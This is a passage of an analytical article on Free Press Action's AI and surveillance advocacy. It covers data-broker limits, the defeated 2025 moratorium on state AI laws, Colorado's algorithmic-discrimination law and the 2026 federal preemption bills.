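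The claim about loyalty goes furthest beyond the evidence. The closest known practice is a US Citizenship and Immigration Services policy, announced in August 2025, of looking for "anti-American" activity when vetting applicants' social media. This tests political views, but only those of people seeking immigration benefits. None of the reporting on ICE's tools describes software that tracks the general public's loyalty to the administration. Aaron's phrase "routinely cause harm" is also stronger than this reporting can support, because the reporting documents how widely agencies use the tools but has much less evidence of how often those tools make mistakes.

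The AI Civil Rights Act would not fix most of what Aaron described, because its duties for users of AI apply only to commercial acts. Even if those duties covered ICE, an audit for bias would not address his complaint about protests, because a tool that located every protester's phone with perfect accuracy, regardless of race, would threaten dissent at least as much as a biased or inaccurate one.

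### Cutting off the data

Free Press Action's other remedy for that problem is to restrict what the government can obtain. The group was already campaigning against the surveillance of protesters during the racial-justice demonstrations of June 2020. In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2020), Sandra Fulton, then its government relations director, spoke of protesters' demands to defund surveillance technology.

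Free Press has for years backed the Fourth Amendment Is Not for Sale Act, which would stop government agencies from buying personal information from data brokers without a court order. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies can avoid seeking a warrant by buying similar data from brokers, and FBI Director Kash Patel has confirmed under oath that the bureau buys location data. The bill passed the House in the last Congress but did not become law, according to *The Antidote to Surveillance Is Solidarity*, an edition of Free Press's newsletter, Pressing Issues.

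A ban on buying personal data would not stop agencies from taking data that another part of government already holds. In February 2025 Free Press held a webinar on the access Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had gained to Americans' personal and financial records. DHS has also sought tax data, a New Mexico unemployment database and records from a Tennessee elementary school, according to American Dragnet's *Foreword, May 2025* (2025).

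On 28 May 2026 Free Press and the Disinfo Defense League launched a broader campaign, Solidarity Over Surveillance, with partners including the NAACP, Common Cause and Fight for the Future. According to Free Press's *Dozens of Civil-Rights and Civil-Liberties Groups Launch 'Solidarity Over Surveillance'* (2026), the campaign aims to stop brokers from selling sensitive data to law enforcement, help residents uncover local surveillance contracts through open-records requests, and support opposition to data centres. Free Press's Nora Benavidez accused DHS and local police of buying data without warrants to "create dossiers about dissenting communities and activists".

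In the newsletter, Benavidez and Amanda Beckham, Free Press's government relations director, reported more progress locally than in Congress. Montana has restricted government purchases of private data. Activists in at least 30 localities have persuaded officials to switch off cameras made by Flock, a licence-plate-reader company, or end contracts with it. A House amendment to ban licence-plate readers failed in May 2026.

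Police use plate readers to find stolen cars and suspects, a benefit Free Press gives little weight in its campaign material. A court-order requirement would keep much of that benefit while making an agency justify each search to a judge, so it is easier to defend than removing the cameras. The campaign's organisers also say they want to resist "the inevitability of AI and surveillance everywhere". That is a more hostile position than Free Press Action took in 2024, when it said the question was who benefits from AI and who controls it.

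### The 2026 accord with AI companies

Trump has preferred agreements with AI companies over rules for them. On 29 September 2026, he and six of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

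Free Press has no known statement on the accord. The accord shares one element, outside audits, with the AI Civil Rights Act, which Free Press Action supports. But the act would let an applicant rejected by a hiring tool sue a company that skipped its audit, a right the voluntary accord does not provide.

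## Opposition to federal limits on state AI laws

In May 2025, Free Press Action joined a coalition opposing an attempt by congressional Republicans to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. It had been wary of federal preemption of state laws since at least 2019, when it warned that a broad federal privacy law could eliminate state civil-rights protections.

### The moratorium and its defeat

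The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 14 May 2025 as section 43201(c) of its part of the budget bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last category covered ordinary scoring software as well as chatbots.

The section exempted state laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits, and general laws that treated AI the same way as other systems doing comparable work. The version that the full House passed on 22 May also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. Federal law would have applied as before.

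In the earlier hiring example, a state ban on job discrimination would probably have survived the moratorium because it applies to paper tests and software scores alike, but a state requirement to audit hiring software for bias would not have. However, the moratorium joined its main exemptions with "and", so a company could have argued that even a general law was exempt only if its main purpose was to help AI. Few civil laws would pass that test. The Institute for Law & AI reads the moratorium more narrowly, as a bar only on state AI laws that were not generally applicable.

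Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium to fit a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, but only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. The new text tied the moratorium to BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband grant programme. Many readers took this to mean that a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the draft contained a separate ten-year ban that would bind every state whether or not it wanted BEAD funds.

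According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 260 state lawmakers (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

At the end of June, Republican Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child-safety laws and some other general laws, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition undid much of the exemption, because a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the proposal "Section 230 on steroids" in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The new text offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure, but she argued that the commerce secretary could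 force states to take the money or lose all their BEAD funds.

EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and helped lead the amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

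Fewer senators opposed preemption itself than the margin suggests. The Center for American Progress attributes the defeat to the way the drafters fitted the moratorium into a budget bill, and notes that Cruz promised to bring it back.

### What Free Press Action signed

Free Press Action was one of many signers of the coalition's first letter, which was addressed to Congress and dated 19 May. The National Consumer Law Center, another signer, published it as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). On 25 June, Demand Progress (2025), the advocacy group that led the coalition, published a letter to the Senate under the same title. In its announcement, *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*, Demand Progress counted more than 140 organisations. Free Press Action also signed this second letter and a third that Demand Progress addressed to Trump on 23 July.

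The coalition's position hardened between May and June. In May the signers asked Congress to reject "this sweeping proposal". By June they wrote that no version of the moratorium would be acceptable, and they called its link to BEAD "budgetary blackmail". They also widened a central claim to cover companies that use harmful software as well as those that make it. That change suits Free Press Action's concerns, because employers and landlords who use software to make decisions usually buy it from someone else.

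Free Press Action's role in two later letters is less certain. Demand Progress announced the first, a November letter against adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, in *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Congress left the ban out. The second announcement, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), concerned a new bill that June. Each announcement names only a handful of signers, and Free Press Action is not among them.

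Free Press covered the moratorium in its own *2025 Fall Update*, but the coalition letters contain the fullest known account of why Free Press Action opposed it. Signing a joint letter is weaker evidence of a group's views than issuing its own statement, and the signers of the first two letters acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the budget bill.

### How well the letters' arguments hold up

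The signers called the moratorium a "total immunity provision". They argued that under it, a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and not have to answer to lawmakers or the public.

The phrase "total immunity" misdescribes the House text. A company that told its hiring tool to reject women would still have violated the federal Civil Rights Act, and probably state discrimination law too. The signers more or less conceded this in the next sentence, where they complained that regulators would struggle to enforce "laws of general applicability", which implies that those laws would have remained in force. The phrase was also less accurate in June than in May, because the House had since added the exemption for criminal penalties.

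A narrower version of the claim is sound. Some harms are covered only by rules written for AI, such as a duty to test a tool before using it. Under the proposal, states could still have passed such rules but could not have enforced them for ten years, and Congress had offered nothing in their place.

The signers' argument about enforcement is stronger than their slogan. They argued that without AI-specific laws, it would often be "virtually impossible" for state regulators to learn enough about a system to apply ordinary discrimination or injury law. This claim is a little too strong, since a state attorney general who suspects discrimination can demand a company's records. But the attorney general needs a reason to suspect it, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. A subpoena also cannot produce a bias test that the company never ran. If nobody has to compare the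 pass rates of 60% and 36%, the company may not have those figures.

The signers' third argument was that people will benefit from AI only if they have reason to trust it. They wrote that holding companies responsible for harm had encouraged people to adopt earlier technologies, including the car. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) also warned that the Senate version would damage public trust, which the Trump administration itself had called essential to innovation.

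The argument is plausible, but the letters contain no measurement of how regulation affects adoption. They use car safety as an example, but Americans had bought cars in huge numbers long before Congress passed a national vehicle-safety law in 1966. That law lets the federal government set safety standards that displace different state standards on the same subject, though people injured in crashes can often still sue. The example supports regulating AI, but it doesn't show that each of the 50 states should do so.

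The coalition argued less convincingly that preemption would contradict M-25-21, the administration's 2025 memo on high-impact AI. That memo governs only federal agencies' use of AI, and an administration can consistently impose safeguards on itself while opposing state rules for companies.

### The case for preemption

Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters of preemption believe that software sold nationally should not have to satisfy dozens of legislatures. They add that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford the lawyers, and that the United States could lose its lead over China because of the delay and expense.

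The point about small firms has some merit. If the paperwork for each state's law cost a vendor $5,000, complying in ten states would cost $50,000. That is 5% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million, but a negligible share of Google's. A state can reduce the burden by exempting small firms or accepting another state's paperwork, but it cannot make other states do the same.

In the June 2026 letter, the coalition replied that the patchwork "has not materialized" and that states had passed very few regulatory laws and had deliberately harmonised them. The laws now in place cover different things. Connecticut, for example, has required employers since October 2026 to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). A company can obey both that law and Colorado's rules on automated decisions,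 but it has to learn and follow each of them, and small firms complain about the cost of doing so.

Free Press Action's preferred solution, a federal minimum standard such as the AI Civil Rights Act, would not remove that cost, because stricter state laws would still apply. It would protect people in states that would otherwise do nothing, but the businesses that want preemption are asking for a limit on how strict state laws can be. The coalition's case against the moratorium was effective, because the moratorium would have replaced the patchwork of state laws with no standard at all.

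The argument about China depends on what a state regulates. State rules on how developers train their most advanced models could affect US competition with China, but requiring an employer in Denver to check a hiring score for bias seems much less likely to make the United States fall behind.

### The Action Plan and the December 2025 order

After the Senate vote, the administration turned to its existing funding and powers. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, it proposed that agencies that distribute AI-related funds should consider a state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. In a letter to Trump sent the same day, the coalition attacked a reported provision to preempt state laws outright. The published plan did not go that far, but it left federal officials to decide which laws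 were prudent.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose BEAD money left over after the cost of building networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. He also asked the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful AI outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

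An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To displace a state law, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Withholding grants is also legally risky, because Congress decides what the money is for and the president can add only conditions that the statutes allow. Before Trump signed the order, members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) that such conditions would "punish communities for insisting on reasonable safeguards" and delay projects meant to close the digital divide. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step.

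The threats could work even without a court victory, since a legislature may drop a bill to avoid losing a grant. The administration also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

The Justice Department has since joined at least two cases brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, one of them against Colorado. In August, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department had also backed the company's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. Fake sexual images were one of the coalition's main examples of the harms states were trying to prevent, so the Minnesota case gives some support to its fear that federal intervention would do more than cut red tape.

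### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law was the only state law Trump criticised by name in the December order. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Users also had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them, and let them appeal adverse decisions. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, so individuals could not sue under it.

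Trump objected that the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. But the law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, a qualifier Trump left out, and it required reasonable care rather than equal results. In the hiring example, the employer could have looked for a tool that predicted good work equally well with a smaller gap between the groups. It could not have raised the second group's scores, because in 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race.

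A better form of Trump's objection is that a cautious company might choose a less accurate tool to stay out of trouble if the most accurate one has the largest gap. Whether that counts as a "false result" depends on whether the score is meant to predict managers' choices or who can do the job.

The law never took effect. Legislators had postponed it to 30 June 2026 when xAI sued in April and the Justice Department intervened. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* also lists a federal injunction among the events that preceded the law's repeal. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Federal pressure was only part of the reason. Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and businesses in the state had lobbied against it since.

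DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado's replacement law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops annual impact assessments, but companies must still make disclosures and keep records when automated tools materially influence important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. A rejected applicant would learn more about the hiring tool than before, but the employer would have no duty under this law to look for the gap in pass rates. Free Press Action wants companies to find discrimination before it does damage, so the change is a substantial loss for the group.

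The weaker Colorado law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on proposed rules for 26 October.

The federal campaign against Colorado's old AI law continued in July 2026, when the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with such laws may be deceiving consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Colorado had already repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC's theory also looks weak for hiring tools, since it is hard to accuse a vendor of deception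 when it openly says it changed its software to reduce a disparity. It might still deter companies that want to avoid a dispute with a federal agency.

### The 2026 preemption bill

Only Congress can settle the matter nationwide. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The sponsors presented it as a way to protect Americans from emerging risks while keeping the country's lead in AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

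Unlike the moratorium, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) included federal rules. It proposed transparency duties, independent audits and whistleblower protection for the developers of the most powerful models. The audits would cover "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a biased hiring score would fall far below that threshold.

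In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would last three years. It seems states could still regulate how an employer uses a score, but they might not be able to make the vendor test its training data for bias, and no federal rule would replace that requirement. Demand Progress and its allies called the draft a federal ban on state regulation of AI. That exaggerates its scope, but they were right that states would give up more than the federal rules would cover.

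The sponsors narrowed the bill over the next seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, it would displace state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and leave states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, which had backed the Platform Transparency Act alongside Free Press Action in 2021, opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill.

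Free Press Action has no known position on the FRONTIER Act. The bill appears to spare the state civil-rights laws that the group has defended since 2019, but it would still preempt some state AI laws. The signers of the July 2025 letter said they were "united" in opposing such preemption. Like the AI Civil Rights Act, the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.
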